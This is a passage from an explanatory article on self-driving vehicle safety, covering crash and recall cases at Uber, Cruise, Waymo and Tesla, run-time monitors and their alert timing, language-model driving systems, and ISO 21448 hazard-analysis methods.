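The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Uber later changed its software to include crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible pedestrian goal, keep an object's motion history when its label changed, and remove the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This shows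 that the sensors had supplied enough information, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other scenes, because Uber already knew which pedestrian the software had to detect.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reaching 7.7 mph before it stopped again.

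In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel published the report of its investigation for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, after which the car was supposed to leave the traffic lane. Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash, but it is dangerous when someone is lying under the car.

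One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. The available data also showed that a pedestrian had been directly ahead and that an impact had followed, but the software did not connect the two. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

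As in Tempe, the software lost track of a person it had already detected. But different measures would have prevented the two injuries. Uber's car needed better prediction of where a pedestrian was going, while Cruise's needed a rule to stay put whenever a person could be underneath, even if the software rated this as unlikely.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after such a collision. In the recall report, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That tenfold range shows how hard it is to estimate how often a rare combination of events will occur. Here the combination was a first crash, a person thrown into a particular lane and a misread impact.

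### How a Waymo decides to pass a school bus

Waymo cars drove past Atlanta school buses that had their stop arms out six times between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). A stop arm is a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while its red lights flash. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. At the time, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered earlier similar incidents very likely.

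Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, explains how the software could go wrong after detecting the bus and starting to respond correctly:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car was yielding, the software calculated that it might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo's software gives priority to public buses and school buses, among other vehicles.
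3. A feature designed to keep the car from impeding such vehicles then made it move again, while the bus's signals were still active.

The feature in step 3 existed before the problem, which appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September. It changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify the car as being in a priority vehicle's way.

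A change to prediction can activate a planning rule that was previously harmless. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 100 for passing a stopped school bus, and a penalty of 200 for impeding a priority vehicle, multiplied by the probability that the car is impeding one. At a probability of 10%, the penalty for waiting is 20, so the car stays where it is. If a new prediction method raises the probability to 60%, the penalty for waiting becomes 120 and the car passes the bus, even though the planner's code hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner may not use penalties like these.

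Waymo gave the rules a fixed order, so the software no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. In the example, this is equivalent to making the first penalty infinite, so a wrong prediction can't outweigh it. This is a better repair for this conflict than improving the predictions alone, since some predictions will always be wrong. But it has no effect if the software fails to recognise that the signals are active.

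Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It counted 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, this is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles involve no school bus, so a more useful figure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drove on, but Waymo's report does not give it. Citations also undercount the problem, since the first known event, on 22 September, led to no citation and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

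### Incidents before and after the fix

The school districts recorded more incidents than Waymo attributed to the defect. By late November, the public school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD) had counted 19 passings since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of these, a student was still in the road.

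Some of the cars in those five cases may still have been running the old software, because the rollout ran from 5 to 17 November. But the defect can't explain any Atlanta incidents that happened between May and the August release.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin district had requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. It said that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). By then, Austin's count was 20, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the latest citation came after the fix (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). By 23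 January 2026, the count had reached 23 (Education Week, 2026).

Suspending service at school times would have narrowed the operational design domain for a few hours a day. Waymo would have lost rides and some passengers would have lost their lift to work, but the suspension would have prevented most such incidents, whatever their cause. This is a strong argument for suspending service temporarily while nobody could be sure that the known defect was the only one.

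### January 2026: a wrong answer from a person

The clearest evidence of another cause is an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

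An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the service through which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

This was a failure to establish which rule applied. The car had stopped, and its software had correctly identified what needed to be checked. A human agent then gave the wrong information, and the NTSB has not yet said why. Possible causes include unclear video, time pressure, a badly designed screen and inattention. In ISO's terms, the incident resembles a multiple-point insufficiency, because it could happen only if the software was uncertain about the signals and the agent was wrong.

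Waymo's fixed order of rules could not help here, since the software apparently accepted that there were no active signals to obey. A better safeguard would take account of how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software puts the probability of active signals at 80% and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

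(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

If wrongly passing a bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the probability that passing is wrong is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. On these assumptions, one agent's "No" is far from enough. The car could ask a second agent, or wait until its own cameras detected that the lights had stopped flashing, but some cars would then block traffic behind a parked bus for longer. Remote agents can also help only a limited number of cars at once. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars waiting at dark traffic lights.

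Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers, and four of those passed before the Waymo moved. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to whether Waymo's cars add risk overall, but it doesn't excuse the Waymo's behaviour, because a company can correct thousands of cars with one update, which is impossible with human drivers.

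### NHTSA's recall query

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA dated the filing 6 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that summarises it. In the filing, NHTSA states that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

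The total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the size of the majority. The public figures suggest that NHTSA knows of many more cases than the districts had announced by January. The Austin and Atlanta districts had together recorded 25 passings by late November 2025, and only four more by 23 January. Either many more followed in the spring, or most of the later cases come from other sources, such as Waymo's reports to NHTSA.

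A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and has received no citations since March 2026. If correct, that is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the problem is gone. Most school buses don't run in the summer holidays, so the period contains roughly five months of normal school traffic. Waymo's own first case also showed that an incident doesn't always lead to a citation. According to Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time.

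The query was still open on 20 November 2026, when Waymo announced its recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately and plans to issue safety recommendations.

### Software fault or functional insufficiency?

Waymo's recall report doesn't establish whether the behaviour in the 2025 recall was a fault, as Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty. However, its description of the defect suggests that the software did what its developers had specified. The feature they built to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles worked, but they hadn't required that it never overrule the duty to stay stopped for a school bus. This points to an insufficiency of specification. The wrong predictions look like a performance insufficiency, provided the new prediction method ran without coding errors.

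The behaviour could reasonably be called a fault. Waymo surely intended its cars to obey school bus laws, and in step 1 they did begin to. If its requirements for the whole vehicle included this, then a car that drove on deviated from its specification, and the planner's design contained a systematic error in the sense of ISO 26262. The fact that the behaviour arrived with a particular release is weak evidence either way, because a new release can expose a gap in the requirements as easily as it can introduce a coding error.

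Functional insufficiency fits the public description better. Waymo had to recall the vehicles however the problem was classified, but the engineering work depends on the classification.

The first difference is in how engineers search for related problems. They could correct a mistyped condition and then look for similar mistakes in the code, but if two sensible rules conflicted in a case nobody had considered, they would also need to examine the other pairs of rules. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, and a change to prediction could affect which pairs conflict on the road. Reviewing each changed component on its own would miss this, so engineers would have to rerun scenarios through the whole system, with the bus stationary long enough that the software might start to predict it was about to leave.

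The other difference is the evidence needed to show that a repair has worked. A test can show that a specific coding error is gone, but showing that a car behaves properly around school buses requires testing it in many kinds of encounters, including with buses seen from the front, from behind and through traffic, on roads with and without a central divider. The rule also has exceptions. In Texas, drivers may proceed before the signals stop if the bus driver waves them on, and traffic on the far side of a divided highway does not have to stop.

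This also affects how to judge the recall. Waymo defined the defect by its mechanism, a car that moves on because it might be impeding a priority vehicle. By that definition, the remedy could be completely successful even though a remote agent's wrong answer later sent a car past a school bus. Nolte and colleagues' approach starts from behaviour, so it would define the hazard as passing a school bus with active signals, whatever the reason. The January incident would then be the same hazard with a different cause. This broader definition is better for safety because a child crossing the road faces the same danger in both cases. NHTSA's decision to examine the causes of all the later incidents is closer to this definition.

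### Driving models that reason in language

Some developers hope that large language models can supply the background knowledge that these systems lacked. Such models are trained on text and images that include tow trucks, wet concrete and school buses, so they may respond sensibly to a scene absent from their driving data. A typical driving version, called a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images, writes a short explanation and outputs a path for the car.

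Waymo has started to combine the two approaches. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses sensor data and a slower, language-based one, built on Google's Gemini model, for rare and complex scenes. In its example, a vehicle is on fire and the road past it may be physically clear, but the slower component can signal that the car should change lanes or turn round.

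Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) tested whether written reasoning improves driving. It used a dataset of explanations that link each driving decision to its causes, such as slowing because a pedestrian is entering a crosswalk, and compared a model that writes such explanations with one that outputs only a path. On difficult scenes, the reasoning model's planned paths were up to 12% more accurate. The model produced a result in 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough to use in a car. In January 2026, Nvidia released a version with about 10 billion parameters for others to test and adapt.

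An accuracy gain of up to 12% is useful but modest. Accuracy here means closeness to the path a human driver took. A safe path can be far from the human one, and a path that is close to it on average can still pass a school bus unsafely.

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) addresses part of this problem with 4,021 recorded driving segments, each showing a type of situation that makes up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Human raters score alternative paths from 0 to 10, and a model gets a high score if its path is close to one they rated highly. *Poutine* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters, won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this dataset with a score of 7.99. A version from an earlier training stage scored 8.12 on a separate set of scenes, nearly as high as the human drivers' own paths.

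That is an impressive result for a small model. But we can't tell from the score how much of it came from reasoning in language, because the training also included many hours of ordinary driving video. The model also only proposes a path of a few seconds in this test and never drives it, so we don't learn what would have happened next. The Tempe software made a series of small mistakes over five seconds, each of which affected the next, and a test of isolated moments is poorly suited to finding such a sequence.

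A model's stated reasons can fail to explain its actions in two ways. They may be inconsistent with the path, as when the text says the car will stop for a bus but the path continues. The Nvidia researchers trained their model with a reward for agreement between the explanation and the path, and report that this raised consistency by 37%. The explanation may also have no influence on the path, even when the two are perfectly consistent, because a model could work out the path directly from the images and write a plausible reason to go with it.

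*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) removed information from driving models and measured how their plans changed. The plans became much worse without data on the car's own motion and route, but removing the written reasoning made only a small difference. The paper concludes that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training. This finding applies to the models it trained, and others may rely more on their written reasoning. In Waymo's *EMMA* (2024), writing out several kinds of reasoning improved planning by 6.7%, but a general description of the scene made no difference.

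A vision-language model's explanation of a driving scene can have little connection to the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested 12 such models on questions about driving scenes and found that they often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or missing, apparently by drawing on general knowledge and hints in the question. In a car, such a model could describe a clear junction in convincing detail while mud covered the camera.

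These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's explanation alone as evidence of safety. In a case like Waymo's school buses, a fluent explanation may not expose the error, because "the bus is waiting for me to clear the road" sounds sensible. A more informative test would edit only the lights and the stop arm in a recording of a stopped bus, then check whether both the explanation and the path change. If only the explanation changes, it describes the signals correctly, but the vehicle would still drive past the children.

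## How a vehicle detects its own limits and what it does then

If mud covers a camera, software cannot restore the hidden part of the image, but the car can stop relying on that camera. To do so, it needs a run-time monitor, a program that checks during the trip whether the driving system is still within its limits. A monitor helps only if the car's response is safer than driving on and starts early enough to work.

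### Three kinds of monitor

Developers can monitor the sensors, the network that interprets their data, or the conditions around the car.

| Monitor | Input | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor self-check | Brightness, sharpness and noise of the raw data over time | Usable, blocked or blinded, for each sensor | Useless data that resemble a plain scene |
| Uncertainty or out-of-distribution measure | Scores and internal values of the perception network | A number for each object or image | Objects that the network confidently misses |
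| ODD check | Position, map, road type, time and weather | Inside or outside the ODD | Local changes missing from the map or weather report |

A camera self-check looks for signs that an image is unusable. A patch that stays the same while the car moves is probably dirt on the glass, and a large area of pixels at maximum brightness is probably glare. Fog over a grey road is harder to recognise because both look smooth and grey.

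A vehicle can fail to detect even snow on its cameras. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes involving a Tesla feature that drives a car slowly through a car park while its user supervises by phone. Snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras, the software did not detect the blockage, and both cars hit parked vehicles. The users didn't stop the cars, although the app showed the obstructed image. Tesla added blockage detection in January 2025. Within about two weeks, it identified further requirements for checking camera visibility and released two more updates to reduce missed blockages from snow and condensation. The original weakness was therefore at least partly an insufficiency of specification.

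A monitor can also use the perception network's results, but a single network's confidence score is a poor guide because it can stay high in unfamiliar conditions. A common alternative is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting values, like the groups of four lidar detectors that Patel and Jung tested. The networks tend to disagree about inputs on which their training gave them little guidance. The standard deviation of their scores measures this disagreement:

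U = √( [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²] / M )

M is the number of networks, p₁ to p_M are their scores for the same object, and p̄ is the average score. Suppose four networks score a roadside shape 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The average is 0.55 and U is 0.30, which is high, since U can't exceed 0.5. If all four scores were 0.55, U would be zero even though none of the networks had identified the shape with confidence. A monitor therefore needs to check the average as well as U.

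Neither number helps if all the networks miss the same person. For a real pedestrian in fog, they might give scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. U is then below 0.01 and the average is close to zero, as they would be for an empty road. This can easily happen because the networks usually learn from the same images. An ensemble of four also needs up to four times the computing power of a single network.

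An out-of-distribution detector measures how unusual an image is compared with the training data. The later layers of a network turn each image into a list of numbers, and the detector calculates its distance from the lists for the training images. It raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. If 1% of ordinary images exceed the threshold and the camera takes ten images per second, the detector produces six false alarms a minute. Requiring several unusual images in a row reduces false alarms but delays every real one. An unusual image may also show something harmless, such as a street decorated for a carnival.

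ODD checks use information from outside the perception network. Software looks up the car's position on a map to find the road type and speed limit, and gets the weather from reports or a rain sensor. These checks can rule out a road before the car reaches it, which a camera check cannot do. But a fog bank 200 metres wide can lie between two weather stations and go unreported, and the flood in San Antonio showed how quickly a map can go out of date.

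### When the response is itself a hazard

The mildest response to an alarm is to slow down. This shortens the stopping distance, but braking for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind. If that driver later reduces speed in the same way, the gap between the two cars shrinks by

lost gap = drop in speed × reaction time of the driver behind

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers complaints about needless braking in Teslas with cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving switched on. Drivers typically reported losing 10–20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a drop of 20 mph (about 9 metres per second) shortens the gap by 13 metres. Most drivers leave more space than that on a motorway, which may help explain why NHTSA identified no collisions in about 25,900 incidents. A full stop from 30 metres per second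 would shorten the gap by 45 metres, and many drivers don't leave that much.

A car can also restrict the function, for example by disabling automated lane changes or by preventing the driver from switching the system on. Keeping the system off at the start of a trip is fairly safe, but switching off automated steering halfway round a bend is unsafe, especially if the driver misses a small symbol on the screen and thinks the car is still steering.

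An alert is useful when a person can take over, but hazardous if it comes too late. If false alerts are frequent, drivers learn over time to ignore alerts.

A driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Stopping in a parking space is usually fine, but stopping in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing may be more dangerous than driving on slowly. The car must also reach its stopping place with whatever sensing it has left. If dirt has blocked its side cameras, crossing two lanes to reach the hard shoulder could be the riskiest part of the trip. Cruise's 2023 crash showed that pulling over can injure someone even when the sensors work.

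Remote assistance is best suited to a car that has already stopped. Waymo's remote operators do not take control of the car (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). They give it advice, which a car travelling at 30 metres per second can't wait for. The advice can also be wrong, as it was in the Austin school bus case, or late because the operators are busy with other cars.

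### The time budget of an alert

On a motorway, the car keeps moving while the monitor detects the problem, the driver reacts and the brakes work. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when fog makes its camera images too poor to rely on. The monitor takes one second to detect this and sound an alert. An attentive driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, and a distracted one, who must first look up and work out what is wrong, reacts in 4 seconds. These reaction times are illustrative. The car then brakes at 7 m/s².

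| Stage | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor recognises the problem | 30 m | 30 m |
| Driver reacts | 45 m | 120 m |
| Car brakes to a standstill | 64 m | 64 m |
| Total | 139 m | 214 m |

If a truck is standing 120 metres ahead when the images become too poor, the attentive driver hits it at about 59 km/h. The distracted driver hits it at the full 108 km/h, before braking at all. An alert one second before impact would barely help either driver.

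To stop within 100 metres with the same delays, the car could travel at no more than about 86 km/h with the attentive driver and 58 km/h with the distracted one. A monitor that warns in time at one speed may therefore warn too late at a higher one, and the highest safe speed depends heavily on what the driver is doing.

The car can gain room by braking gently as it sounds the alert. If it slows at 2 m/s² during the distracted driver's four seconds, the total distance falls from 214 to 169 metres. The speed drops by 8 metres per second in that time, so a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds closes the gap by about 12 metres, which is usually acceptable for the distance saved.

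At level 3, the driver doesn't have to watch the road, and so needs more notice to take over than a driver who is watching. If the car gives ten seconds' notice at 108 km/h, it travels 300 metres before any braking. A car that enters fog without warning can't assume the next 300 metres are clear, so it has to slow down safely on its own while the driver gets ready to take over.

### Tesla's degradation detection

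The timing of alerts is central to NHTSA's open investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 driver-assistance system. FSD relies only on cameras, a choice that engineers dispute. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and installed it by software update. NHTSA has raised concerns about this system but has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

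The investigation began on 17 October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. This is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert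 until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the system's degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had been running it. It would apparently have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns apply to both the original and the updated system.

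The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period, and is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Calculating a reliable crash rate for FSD in fog or glare would require a fuller count and the number of miles driven in those conditions.

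On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due by 12 August. Several match the stages of the time budget. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise a visibility problem after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers before disengaging, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all. NHTSA excludes conditions that the car can clear, for example with wipers or headlights.

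NHTSA also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen can easily miss a silent alert, so the change could slow drivers' reactions even if detection improved. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as reducing nuisance alarms, and NHTSA asked for any studies behind the change. It also requested material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing.

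NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

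Tesla generally says that FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to Reuters, as cited in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. An attentive driver can often recognise fog without an alert but may not know which kinds of glare disable the cameras, and some drivers won't be attentive.

According to NHTSA's closing summary of PE24031, Tesla also claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the camera's raw readings instead of a processed image. That could preserve detail in bright scenes, but it can't recover what a saturated pixel failed to record or light that dust has blocked. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

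Tesla bases its broader safety case on crash rates. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) cites Tesla data showing 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These figures combine all weather conditions, so they can't show whether alerts in fog or glare come in time.

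By November 2026, news outlets had reported no recall, closure of the investigation or published reply from Tesla. Tesla had meanwhile begun releasing FSD version 15, which monitors drivers' attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*. If drivers look away for longer as a result, the car will travel further and faster before they react. Tesla would need faster detection or automatic slowing to make up for this.

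### San Francisco, December 2025: many cars need help at once

An overloaded remote-assistance centre can affect a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes ask remote assistance for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

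The cars coped fairly well at first. As the outage continued into the evening, they came to more dark junctions and sent more requests, which increasingly overloaded remote assistance, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a later city hearing. Cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

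A small overload is enough to cause long waits. Suppose the remote agents can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends 5, so the agents are idle three-quarters of the time. If an outage raises requests to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by 5 cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next request takes 15 minutes to reach an agent. A centre with plenty of staff for independent requests can therefore fail when one event causes many cars to need help at once, just as heavy rain can disable several sensors at once.

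The waiting cars also made the problem harder to clear. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Agents may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco cited three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo admitted to the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo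 paused its service during the outage and later apologised at a city hearing, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the immediate cause, since the cars could cross dark junctions but there were too few people to answer their confirmation requests. But the requests were also a design choice. Waymo says it introduced them out of caution during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. This time both the fleet and the outage were larger. In ISO's terms, this can be seen as an insufficiency of specification, because a requirement to confirm is incomplete without a limit on how many cars may need confirmation at once and a plan for when that limit is exceeded.

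Waymo can now message its whole fleet during a regional outage so that cars at dark traffic lights no longer need to contact remote assistance, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A car's own cameras can't show that the dark light ahead is part of a large outage, so the message provides that information.

### Missed limits and needless stops

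Waymo's change reduces needless waiting, but it also removes a check. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the outage, and it would be wrong to treat those as four-way stops. Waymo's November 2026 recall over manual traffic control shows that such junctions can still cause problems.

Every monitor involves a similar trade-off, because a more sensitive one usually raises more false alarms. Suppose a car drives for 1,000 hours (60,000 minutes), and its sensing is too poor for safe driving during 60 of those minutes. The table compares two hypothetical settings of the same monitor.

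| Setting | Poor minutes detected | Poor minutes missed | Good minutes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: detects 99%, false alarm in 1% of good minutes | 59.4 | 0.6 | 599 |
| Strict: detects 90%, false alarm in 0.1% of good minutes | 54 | 6 | 60 |

With the sensitive setting, 91% of the alarms are false even though the monitor is right 99% of the time. The strict setting removes about 540 false alarms but misses ten times as many dangerous minutes.

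The right threshold depends on the response it triggers. A false alarm every 100 minutes is a nuisance if the vehicle only slows slightly, but indefensible if it stops in a motorway lane. Developers can therefore use a sensitive threshold for gentle slowing and a strict one for a full stop. This works better than using one threshold for every response, provided that gentle slowing does reduce the danger.

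NHTSA investigated complaints of needless braking in a group of 695,000 Teslas. It found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed its software in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, and NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low.

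Three days later, in its request about FSD, NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking related to poor visibility. It also asked whether those changes had led to more missed detections. No public evidence shows that they did, but the question is worth asking because drivers notice and complain about needless braking, whereas a car that fails to recognise fog on an empty road gives them nothing to report. A developer who adjusts a monitor mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to increase its missed detections. To correct for this, engineers have to search recordings of fog and glare for cases where the monitor should have raised an alarm but didn't.

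## How engineers search for triggering conditions

A monitor can warn about fog or glare only if its developers knew that fog and glare cause trouble. ISO 21448 therefore makes the search for triggering conditions a separate step, after developers have decided which vehicle behaviours are dangerous.

### The order of work in ISO 21448

ISO arranges the work in four clauses:

1. Developers specify the function, its design and the known limits of its sensors and algorithms.
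2. They identify hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, evaluate the risk and set acceptance criteria for the risk that will remain.
3. They search for the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause the hazardous behaviour, and estimate whether the system responds acceptably to each condition.
4. Where it doesn't, they change the system or restrict its use, then update the specification.

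ISO 26262 handles the risk evaluation in step 2 differently. Its table of integrity levels, which Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, works like a sum of three ratings. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means hardest to control. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower total is labeled QM.

Suppose automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard for no reason on a motorway with another car close behind. Engineers might rate the severity 2 and the controllability 3. If they rate exposure 4 because cars often follow closely, the total is 9 and the hazard gets level C. With an exposure of 2, it gets level A. Under ISO 21448, engineers analyse the hazard further in both cases because severity and controllability are above zero. They give it an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of needless braking,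 instead of a level.

An integrity level determines how strictly developers must guard against faults, but guarding against faults does not help a camera see through fog. How often the hazard occurs still matters, but developers can estimate that properly only after they have found the triggering conditions.

### Guide words for emergency braking

Engineers can identify hazardous behaviour with a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method developed for chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team combines a part of the system, a parameter and a guide word, such as "valve", "flow" and "too much", and discusses what would happen. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for driving tasks, so the team has to adapt the existing ones.

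For AEB, the parameter is braking. For example, a car driving at 50 km/h towards a stationary car would just stop in time if it braked at 7 m/s² over the last 13.8 metres.

| Guide word | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The car does not brake | It hits the other car at 50 km/h |
| Late | It starts to brake half a second late | It hits at about 35 km/h |
| Less | It brakes at 5 m/s² | It hits at about 27 km/h |
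| Too short | It releases the brakes halfway | It hits at about 35 km/h |
| More | It brakes harder than necessary | A car behind may hit it |
| Without cause | It brakes on an empty road | A car behind may hit it |

The team then looks for causes of each deviation. For "late", they might identify a pedestrian hidden by a van, or a tracker that needs several detections to confirm an object. For "less", they might identify a wet road. If the software calculates its braking point for dry asphalt, the wet road is a triggering condition and the fixed assumption about grip is the insufficiency.

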